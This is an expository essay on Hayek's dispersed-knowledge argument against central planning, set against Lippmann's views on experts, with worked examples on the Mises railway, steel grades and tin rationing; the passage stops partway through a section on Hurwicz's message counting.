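# Hayek on Dispersed Knowledge and Central Planning, Compared with Lippmann on Experts and Public Decisions

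## Two writers and the problem of governing what nobody can see whole

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian economist, and Walter Lippmann (1889–1974), an American journalist, both began from the observation that a modern society is too large and intricate for anyone to understand as a whole. Hayek argued that central planning cannot direct an economy well, because much of the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people who cannot simply hand it over. Lippmann's first concern was democracy, in which voters and their representatives judge events they never see. In 1922 he proposed independent bureaus of experts to report the facts, but by 1925 he expected less of experts. In 1937 he too attacked economic planning, and in a letter of 12 March that year he acknowledged Hayek's help. *Liberalism in Crisis and the Promise of a Reconstructed Liberalism* (Boettke and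 Candela, 2019) quotes the letter from Lippmann's papers.

Lippmann studied at Harvard, where, as Colin-Jaeger recounts in *Reconstructing Liberalism*, he was a Fabian socialist (one who hoped to reach socialism by gradual reform) and learned much from the philosopher William James. He found his subject through the First World War. In 1918 he went to France as an army captain and wrote propaganda leaflets for German soldiers. In 1920 he and a colleague, Charles Merz, studied three years of the *New York Times*'s reports on the Russian Revolution and concluded that the paper had repeatedly misled its readers. Writing propaganda and studying news coverage had shown him how little citizens might know about events, while democratic theory assumed that they knew roughly what was going on.

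Hayek studied economics in Vienna and attended the private seminar of Ludwig von Mises, whose 1920 article began the modern debate about planning. From the early 1930s he taught at the London School of Economics. The Depression had discredited free markets in the eyes of many people, and by 1935, as Hayek noted in an essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), proposals for a planned economy were common in Britain. These proposals also drew on the experience of the First World War, when governments had set up offices to allot food and raw materials. Many socialists later took this as proof that central direction worked, perhaps better than competition.

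### The Great Society

Lippmann took the name "Great Society" from Graham Wallas, an English political scientist who had taught him at Harvard and used it as the title of a 1914 book. (It is unrelated to President Johnson's programme of the 1960s.) Wallas meant large industrial society, whose connections reach beyond anyone's direct experience. A villager who grew his own grain could see most of what decided whether he ate, but a factory worker's bread depends on harvests, freight rates and bank credit on other continents that he will never see.

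Colin-Jaeger sums up Lippmann's view of what this does to knowledge as making it local and fragmentary. People know things from where they stand, and the total is more than one brain could hold or anyone has the time or attention to look into. Lippmann therefore thought that democratic theory rested on a fiction, the omnicompetent citizen, who could judge every public question. The fiction may have worked well enough for an ancient Greek city or the small communities Thomas Jefferson had in mind, but it did not suit the United States of 1922. Electing a representative did not help, because the representative has the same kind of mind as the voter. Lippmann described Congress as a gathering "of blind men in a vast and unknown world".

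If the limits on knowledge apply to everyone, they apply to officials and experts too, so Lippmann had to explain why a bureau of experts would see any better than Congress. Hayek didn't face this difficulty, because he asked how people could act sensibly together when nobody sees the whole.

### What "central planning" meant, and what it did not

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek began with the ordinary sense of "planning", which is making connected decisions about how to use what we have. In this sense, a baker ordering flour for next week is planning, and so is everyone else in business. The dispute was over who should plan and was, he wrote, "not a dispute about whether planning is to be done or not". Central planning means that one authority directs the whole economy under one plan, while competition means that many separate people plan, each for his own affairs.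 Hayek also mentioned a halfway house in which organised industries do the planning. He called this monopoly, and remarked that many people talk about it but few like it when they see it.

Ten years earlier Hayek had defined central planning more carefully. He treated it as a method, separate from the aims it might serve. Socialists wanted it in order to redistribute the income from property, but an aristocratic dictatorship could use the same method to enrich an elite and would face the same difficulties. He also distinguished central direction from lawmaking. A government that works out a good permanent framework of property and contract law is planning in a sense, but it lets people adapt to daily changes themselves, whereas under central direction the authority orders the adaptations. Hayek thought existing property law could be improved, and he did not defend complete laissez-faire.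 He complained that economists had badly neglected the question of which legal framework makes competition work best.

Central direction also comes in degrees. In its most extreme form, the authority owns everything, including consumer goods, and can order any person to do any job. Most socialists of the time had in mind a system that left people free to choose their work and their purchases but centralised the rest. In the mildest form, one authority decides only who may control how much of the community's resources. Hayek thought that a system with any less central direction could not reasonably be called socialism.

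Hayek's definition was narrower than common usage, which suited his case. He admitted that most believers in planning who were not economists imagined something a government could attempt within a system of private property. He thought such half-measures self-defeating, since each would require another, but he expressly set them aside in the 1935 essay. So even a successful argument against central planning, as he defined it, does not by itself settle anything about a rail regulator or a housing programme.

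### Neurath's economy without money, and Mises's reply

Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian economist and philosopher, did propose central planning in the full sense, and he briefly held an office from which to attempt it. He had studied the economics of the Balkan wars and then worked in the Austrian War Ministry, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* supplement, Mises gave him some brief and reluctant help. He came away convinced that a peacetime economy could use the methods of a war economy, and he made the case in a 1919 collection, *Durch die Kriegswirtschaft zur Naturalwirtschaft* ("Through the War Economy to the Economy in Kind"). In January of that year he presented his ideas to the revolutionary government of Bavaria and to the Munich workers' council, and in March the government put him in charge of socialisation. He stayed in the post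 through two short-lived soviet republics, until troops suppressed the second, and a court later convicted him for his part.

Neurath objected that money profit is a bad guide to welfare. In *Total Socialisation*, a pamphlet with a preface dated July 1919 that appears in his *Economic Writings* (2004), he cited owners in the Dutch colonies who had burned their spice plantations to keep prices up. Goods that the poor badly needed went unmade because the poor could not pay for them. He wanted to replace profit with a plan drawn up "in kind", meaning in physical quantities. Industry-wide associations would report to a central economic administration, which would keep a set of linked tables. The table for each material would show how much the country imported, produced, exported, consumed and held in stock. Whatever left one table would appear in another, so coal leaving the coal table might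 enter the steel table as fuel. The administration would use the tables to work out several complete plans, each showing how much housing, food, clothing, education, work and illness it would bring to different groups of people. The people's representatives would then choose one. Farmers and craftsmen could carry on in co-operatives, provided their output fitted the plan.

None of this was measured in a common unit, and Neurath did not want one. He thought that choosing between whole ways of living required judgement that no calculation could replace.

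Mises answered in the spring of 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He granted that a socialist state could keep money for consumer goods. People would swap their rations, with a teetotaller trading away his beer, and these swaps would establish exchange rates. But the community would own all the machines, ore and factories, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Without those prices, planners would have no way to compare the costs of two methods of making the same thing.

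His example was a railway. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers offer two routes between the same towns. The tunnel route takes 5,000 tons of steel and 1,000,000 hours of labour, and the valley route takes 8,000 tons and 700,000 hours. The valley route uses 3,000 more tons and saves 300,000 hours, so it is cheaper only if a ton of steel is worth less than 100 hours of labour. If a ton is worth 80 hours, the valley route takes the equivalent of 1,340,000 hours and the tunnel route 1,400,000. If it is worth 120, the valley route takes 1,660,000 and the tunnel route 1,600,000. The engineers' drawings don't show how much steel is worth relative to labour, because that depends on what else people throughout the economy could do with both. In a market, the prices of steel and labour convey it roughly.

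Marxists had suggested something like counting all costs in hours of labour, including the hours that went into materials such as steel. Mises gave two objections. First, an hour of a surgeon's work is not equivalent to an hour of a porter's, and only a market sets a ratio between them. Second, labour hours ignore the scarcity of materials. He imagined two products that each embody ten hours of labour in all, one using two units of a scarce raw material and the other using one. They have the same value in labour accounting, although the first uses twice as much of the scarce material.

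Some socialists saw the difficulty too. Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the German Social Democrats, argued for keeping money under socialism. In *The Labour Revolution*, he imagined a factory that traded a threshing machine for 40 pigs, 100 hundredweight of flour, 20 of butter and 2,000 eggs, and asked how its bookkeeper would tell whether it had gained or lost.

Hayek later wrote, unfairly, that Neurath had been "quite oblivious" of these difficulties. Thomas Uebel, in his introduction to Neurath's writings, shows that Neurath had been saying since 1909 that calculation in kind leaves some choices without a single best answer, but did not regard this as fatal. Neurath also had a point about the limits of money. Mises partly conceded it, agreeing that a calculation of the profit from a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, but he thought people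 could weigh such things directly, alongside the accounts. Weighing things directly seems reasonable for a waterfall but hopeless for the thousands of half-finished goods that pass between factories, about which nobody has any feelings to consult, and Neurath never gave a satisfactory reply to that problem.

Mises sometimes called socialism "impossible", and the word misled people. As Hayek explained, he meant that rational calculation would be impossible under socialism, though factories would still run. Mises even allowed that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without calculating, but he added that no such economy exists.

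Hayek's objection to planning differed from Mises's, as the railway example shows. Mises assumes the planners have the list of tons and hours and denies that they can add it up, whereas Hayek asks how they got the list. Uebel calls the first the rationality problem and the second the information problem. The two overlap in places, since Mises also remarked that no single mind could master all the possibilities of production. Hayek took a while to separate them, and he admitted in the preface to his 1948 collection that he did "not yet quite" see his essays on socialist calculation as applications of his ideas about knowledge when he wrote them.

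### The works, in order

- 1922: Lippmann, *Public Opinion*. Why people misjudge a world they cannot see, with the proposal for intelligence bureaus, independent offices that gather and report facts but take no decisions.
- 1925: Lippmann, *The Phantom Public*. A smaller role for voters and for experts.
- 1935: Hayek (editor), *Collectivist Economic Planning*. Critical essays, among them Mises's article of 1920 in English.
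- 1937: Hayek, "Economics and Knowledge". His first essay on how people come by the knowledge that economic theory assumes they have.
- 1937: Lippmann, *The Good Society*. An attack on planning and a defence of government by general rules, laws announced in advance that apply to everyone.
- 1940: Hayek, "Socialist Calculation: The Competitive 'Solution'". A reply to socialists such as the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who wanted a planning board to set prices and correct them by trial and error.
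- 1944: Hayek, *The Road to Serfdom*. A popular book on where planning leads politically.
- 1945: Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". The best-known statement of his argument.
- 1960: Hayek, *The Constitution of Liberty*. A long treatise on freedom and the rule of law.

Lippmann's view of experts changed over time, so the label "expert-centred", often used to contrast him with a Hayek who trusted local knowledge, fits the Lippmann of 1922 best. Even then, as Colin-Jaeger points out, he wanted experts to advise and leaders to decide. Scholars disagree over whether he ever favoured technocracy, in which experts hold the power to decide. By 1925 he had given experts a smaller role, and in 1937 he and Hayek were attacking the same opponents.

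Three questions help in comparing Hayek and Lippmann at any point in their careers. The first is which knowledge can be passed to a centre. Tons of coal are easy to report in a table, but a foreman's sense that a machine is about to fail is very hard to communicate. The second is who should decide. This is a separate question because an office may know a great deal and have no power, as Lippmann intended for his bureaus, or have power and know very little. The third is how errors are discovered. A firm that picks the wrong route for its railway learns of the mistake by losing money. Mises thought that a socialist administration could not judge the success of such a project either beforehand or afterwards.

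## The knowledge a central planner cannot collect

Mises granted his railway engineers their list of tons and hours. Over some thirty years Hayek gave several reasons why a central authority could never draw up a good one for a whole economy, and later writers often lump them together as "the knowledge problem". They come apart into five claims:

- There is too much to collect.
- It changes before anyone at the centre can use it.
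- Statistics leave out details that matter.
- Some of it is skill that the skilled person cannot put into words.
- Some of it does not exist until competition brings it out.

Faster and cheaper reporting weakens Hayek's arguments about the quantity of knowledge a planner would need and the delay in getting it. It helps the planner much less with knowledge that consists of skill, and hardly at all with facts that nobody has yet found.

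### Given to whom?

Economic theory in the 1930s started from "data": what people wanted, what resources there were and which techniques were available. The word means "things given", and in his 1937 essay "Economics and Knowledge" Hayek asked to whom they were given. He teased economists for writing "given data", which is redundant and doesn't answer that question. The data could be the facts as an observing economist would know them, or what each person in the economy knows or believes when he decides what to do. Hayek thought economists had slid from one meaning to the other, and so ended up assuming that everyone in their theories knew whatever the economist knew.

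The slip does no harm with one person, whose actions fit together because she decides on them all in one plan. With many people, each plan depends on what the others will do. In Hayek's example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, while would-be buyers save for a certain number. If the suppliers are preparing for 1,000 houses and the buyers are saving for 700 (invented figures), somebody's plan must fail. Economists use "equilibrium" for a state in which nobody has reason to change course. Hayek therefore defined it as a state in which people's plans are compatible. Economists then have to explain how people learn enough to make their plans compatible. They usually assumed a perfect market in which everybody already knows everything relevant, which assumes what they needed to explain.

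Hayek called the missing subject the "division of knowledge" and considered it at least as important as the division of labour. He admitted that economists were "still pretty much in the dark" about how people's knowledge comes into line. He also saw that people's plans can be compatible only because some of them never come across a fact that would have changed their minds, so compatible plans can still waste resources. To do as well as an all-knowing dictator, an economy would need more, probably including a chain of overlapping knowledge. For example, a wagon-builder knows that his steel could go into bridges, a bridge-builder knows it could go into wagons, a shipbuilder knows it could go into bridges, and so on through all the uses of steel.

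Anyone who wants to explain how an economy is coordinated faces this problem, including defenders of markets, so it is not yet an argument against planning. Eight years later Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used it against the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter had written that when consumers value the goods they buy, they also value the machines and materials used to make them, so rational calculation was possible without markets for machines. Hayek replied that this would follow only for someone who also knew all the conditions of supply, which nobody does.

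If data are whatever people believe, some of them will be false. Hayek described the scattered pieces of knowledge as "frequently contradictory", and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Scheall (2015), in *A brief note concerning Hayek's non-standard conception of knowledge*, concludes that Hayek cannot have meant justified true belief, which is what philosophers since Plato have usually meant by knowledge. A planning board that collected everything people "knew" would have conflicting reports and would still have to find out which to trust.

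### What experts know, and what a shipper knows

In the 1945 essay, Hayek granted that a body of suitably chosen experts may be best placed to command the best scientific knowledge available, by which he meant knowledge of general rules. He added that this was "merely shifting the difficulty to the problem of selecting the experts", but did not develop the remark. The difficulty is that either people who lack the expertise must judge who has it, or the experts must choose one another. Hayek was willing to assume that this problem had been solved because he thought scientific knowledge was only a small part of the knowledge an economy depends on.

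Much of the knowledge a central planner cannot collect is local knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. In Hayek's examples, a shipper earns his living by finding cargo for tramp steamers (freighters without a fixed route) that would otherwise sail empty or half full. An estate agent's knowledge is almost entirely about which opportunities are currently open. Someone else knows of a machine that is idle part of the time, or of surplus stock that could keep a factory running when supplies are interrupted. These facts are not in textbooks, and most of them will be useless in a month.

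Hayek complained that people looked down on such knowledge. A shipper who saves a whole voyage by filling an empty hold leaves society with more to use, as does an inventor whose engine saves a ship a tenth of its coal. But people saw the inventor as a benefactor and thought the shipper had merely taken advantage of knowing something. Hayek blamed economists in particular, because a theory in which everyone already has all the facts leaves no useful work for someone who finds them.

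All these examples concern knowledge that people can put into words. The shipper could write on a postcard that the steamer has room for 500 tons and sails on Tuesday. The 1945 essay never uses the word "tacit", although later readers often find the idea there. *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* (Festré and Østbye, 2024) quotes the economist Mario Rizzo's distinction between local knowledge that a person could put into words, usually with some effort, and local knowledge that he holds tacitly. Treating all local knowledge as tacit makes Hayek's case look stronger than it is, because nobody could then report any of it to a planner. Since the shipper can easily report a half-empty ship, Hayek needed other reasons why reporting it to a central board would work worse than leaving the shipper to act on it.

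### Too much to collect

Two American economists, F. M. Taylor and W. C. Roper, and H. D. Dickinson in England had argued that a socialist state with complete information could work out what to produce from the same equations that theorists use to explain prices under competition. In 1935 Hayek admitted that this argument was not illogical. He then went through what the planners would have to put into the equations.

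The planners would need an inventory of everything already in existence. Two lathes of the same model are different goods if one is worn out, or if one stands in a town with no work for it. The planners would therefore have to list every machine, tool and building separately, along with every batch of goods that differed from others in place, packing or age. For each item, they would need to know its technical properties and the cost of repairing it or moving it to where it might be more useful. They would also need to know all the technical methods known in every trade. If consumers were free to choose, the planners would need lists of how much of each good people would buy at every possible combination of prices, since the amount of bread a family buys depends on the price of potatoes. These lists would need constant revision because tastes change.

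Hayek guessed that an advanced society had at least hundreds of thousands of distinct products, so a planner would also have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations together for every round of decisions. He thought nobody could do this in a lifetime with the means known in 1935.

Hayek anticipated the objection that a central plan could be rough, and asked how detailed it would have to be to do about as well as competition, which is itself never perfect. He answered that a firm's success or failure depends on many small savings, as when a manager uses a little less of one material or substitutes another. A central authority that leaves these decisions to the manager has not really replaced him, and one that makes them itself needs the facts he would have acted on.

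As Hayek read him, the Cambridge economist Maurice Dobb suggested that socialism would be worth having even if consumers lost their freedom to choose. Planners would then no longer need lists of what people would buy. Hayek agreed that this simplified matters, but the authority would still have to rank its own aims and know about production equipment such as lathes.

This claim depends more on the state of technology than the other four do, and Hayek partly concedes this when he refers to the means "known at present". By 1968 he seems to have put less weight on the difficulty of the arithmetic. In a lecture that year, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he accepted that an economy could produce more than it does if everything anybody knew or could find out were available at one point and ready to enter into a computer. But he denied that anyone could gather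 all that knowledge in one place.

### Out of date on arrival

A slow planner could draw up a good plan if nothing changed in the meantime. But Hayek wrote in the 1945 essay that "economic problems arise always and only in consequence of change". He suspected that most supporters of planning thought change was rare. In their view, a plant needs real decisions when it is built or adopts a new process, and after that it more or less runs itself.

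Hayek argued against this from the experience of businessmen. Keeping costs from rising takes much of a manager's energy, and two firms with identical equipment can have very different costs. Even a big mechanised plant keeps going only because it can get roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things from outside at short notice. When one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. He thought economists overlook all this because they study national totals, which are far steadier than the details beneath them. The totals hold steady, he argued, because people make deliberate adjustments every day. An economy has too few elements for random changes to cancel out the way heads and tails do over many coin tosses.

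Hayek offered no figures, and he limited the test to competitive industries. The amount of daily change must vary a great deal between a waterworks and a dress shop. Still, the general picture is hard to dispute. For example, if a report of a half-empty steamer takes a week to reach the board and the reply takes another week, a ship that sails on Tuesday will have left before the reply arrives. With a telephone, the report arrives in a minute, and the only delay left is the time the board needs to decide.

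Better communication does weaken the claim about delay, but it also helps Hayek's side, because the telephone the shipper uses to call the ministry can also reach every merchant in the port. Hayek compared passing what people know to one authority with giving people the little extra information they need to fit their plans to everyone else's, and faster communication improves both. The person on the quay still has the advantage of being able to act on what he sees without first describing it to anyone.

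### What a total leaves out

Suppose a planning authority wants 2,000 railway wagons (all figures here are invented). Each wagon takes 6 tons of soft steel, which workers can bend into shape, and 4 tons of hard steel for the wheels and springs. Neither kind can replace the other, because hard steel cracks when bent and soft wheels wear out. Two regions, East and West, each report a stock of 10,000 tons of steel. At 10 tons a wagon, that is enough for 1,000 wagons in each region, so the authority orders 1,000 from each and sees no reason to move steel between them.

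| Region | Soft steel (tons) | Hard steel (tons) | Total reported (tons) | Wagons ordered | Wagons possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| West | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

East runs out of hard steel after 250 wagons, and West runs out of soft steel after 500. The country gets 750 wagons instead of 2,000 and has 12,500 tons of steel left unused. Yet it had exactly the steel that 2,000 wagons need, 12,000 tons of soft and 8,000 of hard. If East trades 3,000 tons of soft steel for 3,000 tons of West's hard steel, each region can build its 1,000 wagons. Both regions would still report 10,000 tons after the exchange, so someone who looked only at the totals could not see why it was worth making, or even that it had taken place.

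This is the mechanism behind Hayek's 1945 remark that statisticians must lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and that a given decision may depend on exactly those differences. It applies directly to Neurath's plan to run an economy from a table for each material.

A sensible ministry would record the grades. That would fix this failure, but steel also differs in thickness, condition and distance from a railway, and omitting any of these could cause another. With ten grades, five thicknesses, four states of wear and fifty depots, the table for steel alone would have 10,000 lines. A planner who tries to keep this detail therefore faces the problem of quantity again.

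Hayek overstated his case when he wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". It cannot enter into totals, but planners could keep a list of individual ships with room to spare, and the cheaper such lists become to send and store, the less planners need to add up. An official still has to decide beforehand which details to collect on the form. The steel that lay by the sea all winter may be useless for one job and fine for another, and the official cannot foresee every job.

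The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar criticism of state planners, but *Markets and Metis* (2024) recounts that he thought capitalist markets also simplified in harmful ways. He had a point, since a price is a single number and leaves out even more than a table does. If Hayek is right, the difference is who decides, because a wagon-builder who reads a price can also go and look at the steel, while an official usually has only the table. Hayek concluded that any workable plan would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

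### Skill that nobody can write down

The form also fails when the person filling it in doesn't know what to write. Hayek came close to this point in 1935. He wrote that much of the technical knowledge people actually use consists in a "technique of thought" by which an engineer quickly finds new solutions when circumstances change, rather than in ready-made knowledge. Colin-Jaeger reads the passage as describing know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. The part about practice is sound, but Hayek did not write that the engineer would be unable to explain his technique. He objected that one or two people at the centre would need this capacity for every trade at once. In a 1937 footnote, he said that the knowledge he had in mind went beyond skill because it included possibilities that a person knows of but does not directly use.

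Two philosophers worked the idea out more fully. Gilbert Ryle of Oxford addressed the Aristotelian Society in London in November 1945, two months after Hayek's essay appeared. In his talk, published as *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945), he argued against the assumption that acting intelligently means first consulting some truths and then applying them. He imagined a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and maxim he can think of. The bad player learns them all by heart but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know when to use that one too. Knowing how to apply truths therefore cannot consist in knowing more truths.

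Ryle held that one can always, in principle if not in practice, state why a skilled person succeeds. But he thought that being told these reasons does not by itself give someone the skill.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, went further. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*. He had explained how this happens a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements. She relies on them while attending to the ride as a whole, and may not know what they are, or may even be wrong about them. If she switched her full attention to the movements, she would fall off. Recognising things works in the same way. A witness might pick a suspect out of a line at once. The British police kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which the same witness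 could assemble the suspect's face, but the result served only as one clue among others.

Polanyi thought patient study could partly turn such knowledge into instructions. Observers with cameras can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and trainers can teach from what they find. But the pupil still has to discover the knack of putting those movements together. Polanyi argued that to the extent a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not told the pupil everything.

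Polanyi's examples weaken Hayek's concession about experts. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but he can't use that knowledge until he has learned to recognise them at the bedside, and doctors keep getting better at this with practice. Festré and Østbye explain that, for Polanyi, even general scientific knowledge cannot exist without tacit knowledge. If he was right, a government that appoints good doctors to a committee gets their judgement only while they keep seeing patients, and it cannot get that judgement from their reports alone.

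Hayek took up the theme in the 1960s. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he broadened the word "knowledge" to cover every human adaptation to the environment that embodies past experience, and added that "not all knowledge in this sense is part of our intellect". His essay *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1963) starts with small children, who speak grammatically without any awareness of the rules of grammar, and he thought the same was true of everything we call skill. He had already hinted at this in 1945, when he remarked that people constantly use symbols and rules whose meaning they do not understand. Oguz (2010), in *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, traces the change from the skills and techniques of thought of the 1930s to the "tacit knowledge" of the 1960s. Oguz judges that Hayek borrowed Polanyi's concept without accepting all its implications, and that he knew it differed from Ryle's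 knowing-how but chose not to stress the difference. According to *Mystery of the unknown*, researchers on business organisations also blur this difference, usually citing Polanyi when they mean Ryle.

One objection applies to both Ryle and Polanyi, and it matters more to the argument about planning than the difference between them. Planners can use skills they do not have, just as generals employ surgeons without knowing surgery. Tacit skill is an obstacle only when the planner's own decision depends on it. Suppose a foreman senses that a machine is about to fail. He cannot say how he knows, but he can still request a new bearing. If 500 foremen send the same request and there are only 200 bearings, the planning board has to rank their hunches. The requests give it no basis for doing so, and adding statements of confidence would not help, because every foreman could claim to be very sure.

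Better communication does not remove this difficulty, but better measurement might. If a sensor on the machine picks up the vibration that the foreman had noticed without realising it, his hunch becomes a number that anyone can read and compare. Carruthers (2022), in *Information and Markets*, argues that the boundary between tacit and formalised knowledge moves as information technology spreads the formalised kind. So the share of skill that nobody can state can change, and Hayek's claim is strongest in trades where nobody has yet worked out what the skilled person is responding to.

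### Facts that nobody has until people compete

Everything so far assumes that somebody has the knowledge. Hayek dropped that assumption in the 1968 lecture. He began by saying that if anyone knew everything economists call data, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to the facts. People hold races, examinations and poetry contests because they don't know who will win. He proposed to treat economic competition the same way, as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused.

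These facts include some that a planner would take as his starting point. People find out through the market which things are scarce, how scarce they are, and even which things count as goods, though textbooks begin with a "given" quantity of scarce goods. The same is true of what people can do. Hayek said that a person's useful abilities consist largely in an ability to notice certain conditions, more than in skills he could list in detail or report to a government agency. He can use this ability only once he has learned from the market what others want and how urgently.

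Suppose a ministry asks a baker for her lowest possible cost per loaf, and she answers 20 pence. A rival then opens across the street and sells at 18. Within a few months, under threat of ruin, she rearranges her ovens and gets her cost down to 17. Her first answer was wrong, although she gave it honestly and the ministry recorded it correctly. Better communication would not have helped, because nobody yet knew the true figure. Hayek had made the same point in 1940, in his reply to Lange. In a passage that Colin-Jaeger quotes, he wrote that the cheapest method has to be discovered afresh "sometimes almost from day to day", often by someone other than the person in charge of the existing plant.

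*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates the two things that defenders of free markets credit to competition: using knowledge already scattered through society, and creating new knowledge through innovation. They are easy to confuse because both appear under the heading of dispersed knowledge. The baker's rival created new knowledge. The shipper with the half-empty steamer uses what others already know, and a good enough bulletin board might serve him in place of competition.

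Governments can run contests too, and Hayek's own examples of competition include the awarding of government contracts. A state might set two bakeries or two design bureaus against each other and keep the better method. Strictly, the discovery argument supports only rivalry between people who are free to try things, and private ownership needs a further argument. But a planner must decide who may enter the contest before he knows who has the good idea. If the best method tends to come from an outsider, as Hayek thought, a list of approved contestants is likely to leave that person out.

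Hayek also called the cost of discovery considerable and said that competition brings its benefits partly by disappointing people. The baker's first plan failed, and in another town the rival might have gone bankrupt. Hayek objected to judging the market "from the top down", against what an all-knowing mind could achieve, and wanted critics to compare it with the other available methods. That is reasonable, but the same standard applies to planning, which should not be judged against a perfectly informed market.

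This is the hardest of the five claims for a planner to answer and, as Hayek pointed out, also the hardest to test. If nobody knows in advance which facts there are to find, nobody can count the ones that competition missed. An experimenter could hide some facts and see whether competitors find them, but Hayek thought the result would be of little interest. He concluded that we can check only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he believed that "the history of civilization" shows emphatically that they do. But those societies also differed in their laws, schools, wars and natural resources, so we would need to compare much more similar societies than that history provides to show how much of the difference was due to competition.

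## How prices pass on what people know

Leaving decisions to the man on the spot solves only part of the problem. A wagon-builder knows his own steel but not whether a distant shipyard needs it more. Hayek admitted in his 1945 essay that almost anything that happens anywhere might affect what such a person ought to do. But he thought that person could get by knowing only how much harder his materials have become to get, compared with other things he could use, and how much more urgently people want what he makes. The causes of these changes don't matter to him. Hayek argued that market prices supply these comparisons, and he used tin as an example.

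### The tin example

In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a new use for it appears somewhere in the world or a source disappears. He deliberately left open which, because the effects are the same. A few people learn of the change directly and buy tin that would have gone elsewhere. Others notice the gap and fill it from other sources, which makes tin more expensive there too. Tin users start to economise, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, so the people who already used them look for replacements. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Nobody has surveyed the whole market. Each trader sees a small part of it, but the parts overlap, and merchants who buy tin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive keep the differences between local prices roughly within the cost of transport.

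To see why the right people use less tin, suppose three firms can each use one tonne a month and the mines supply three (the figures are invented).

| Firm | Most it would pay for a tonne | At £15,000 | At £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | £30,000 | buys | buys |
| Cannery | £24,000 | buys | buys |
| Pewter maker | £18,000 | buys | does not buy |

At £15,000 a tonne, all three firms buy tin. Then a mine floods and supply falls by a third, to two tonnes. The firms bid against one another, and the pewter maker drops out once the price passes £18,000. Any price between £18,000 and £24,000, such as £20,000, would now match demand to supply. The two tonnes go to the firms that value them most, and are worth £54,000 to them in total. If an official instead cut every firm's ration by a third, and each firm's output fell in proportion, the same tin would produce £48,000 of value. To do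 as well as the market, the official would need to know what a tonne is worth to each firm, and each firm would have a reason to exaggerate. The pewter maker stops buying without ever hearing about the flood, because tin now costs more than it is worth to him.

Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, describes a price in Hayek's account as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond to it. A ministry could notify the pewter maker of the flood, but he would lose business by acting on the notice.

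"Worth" here means what a firm will pay, which depends on what its customers can pay. If the cannery feeds poor families and the pewter maker sells tankards to rich ones, the pewter maker may outbid the cannery. Neurath's complaint that the poor cannot buy goods they need applies here too.

Hayek also went a little too far in saying that causes are of no interest. The pewter maker should close his workshop and wait if the miners will pump out the water in six weeks, but he should learn to work another metal if a new industry has started buying tin permanently. Today's price is the same in both cases, so he needs to know the cause. Where people trade tin for delivery next year, the price of that tin gives him part of the answer, but many goods have no such market.

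### The condition for the best use of tin

Economists already had an exact condition for making the best use of known resources, and Hayek cited it at the start of his essay. The marginal rate of substitution between two goods is the amount of one that a user would give up for a little more of the other. The condition is that this rate must be the same in all uses. For goods i and j, and for any users a and b who use some of both:

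MRS of i for j (user a) = MRS of i for j (user b)

Suppose the solder maker would give up 3 kg of copper for another kilogram of tin, while the pewter maker would give up a kilogram of tin for 1.5 kg of copper. Both gain if they trade at 2 kg of copper per kilogram of tin, so the metal was not yet in its best use. They can keep gaining from trade until they value tin at the same rate in copper. Market prices let them reach the same result without meeting. Both firms face the same prices, so if tin costs twice as much per kilogram as copper, each adjusts its purchases until its own rate is 2. In the table above, where each firm takes a whole tonne or nothing, the condition is only that everyone who gets tin values it at or above the price and everyone else values it at or below the price.

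Only someone who already has all the facts could apply the condition directly. But Hayek concluded from it that even a person who knew everything about a small economy would attach a number to each scarce thing, showing its importance relative to the others. After each change, that person would consult the numbers instead of solving the whole problem again. Socialists who wanted a planning board to set prices agreed with Hayek that such numbers were needed, but disagreed with him about where they could come from.

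### Counting the messages

Hayek thought the most significant fact about the price system was its "economy of knowledge", or how little each participant needs to know to act rightly, but he didn't measure it. Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist inspired by the planning debate, made measurement possible. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a centre, and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Markets fit this definition, as do ministries that collect forms and issue orders. Economists could then ask how large the messages have to be.

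When n traders exchange k goods, only the ratios between prices matter, so one good can serve as money and the other k − 1 need prices. Each trader proposes how much of each good to buy or sell. His purchases must cost as much as his sales bring in, so k − 1 of his quantities determine the last one. Total purchases of each good must also equal total sales, so the proposals of n − 1 traders determine those of the remaining trader. The complete message therefore contains k − 1 prices and (n − 1)(k − 1) quantities, or n(k − 1) numbers in all. Three traders with three goods need 6 numbers, and 1,000 traders with 100 goods need 99,000.

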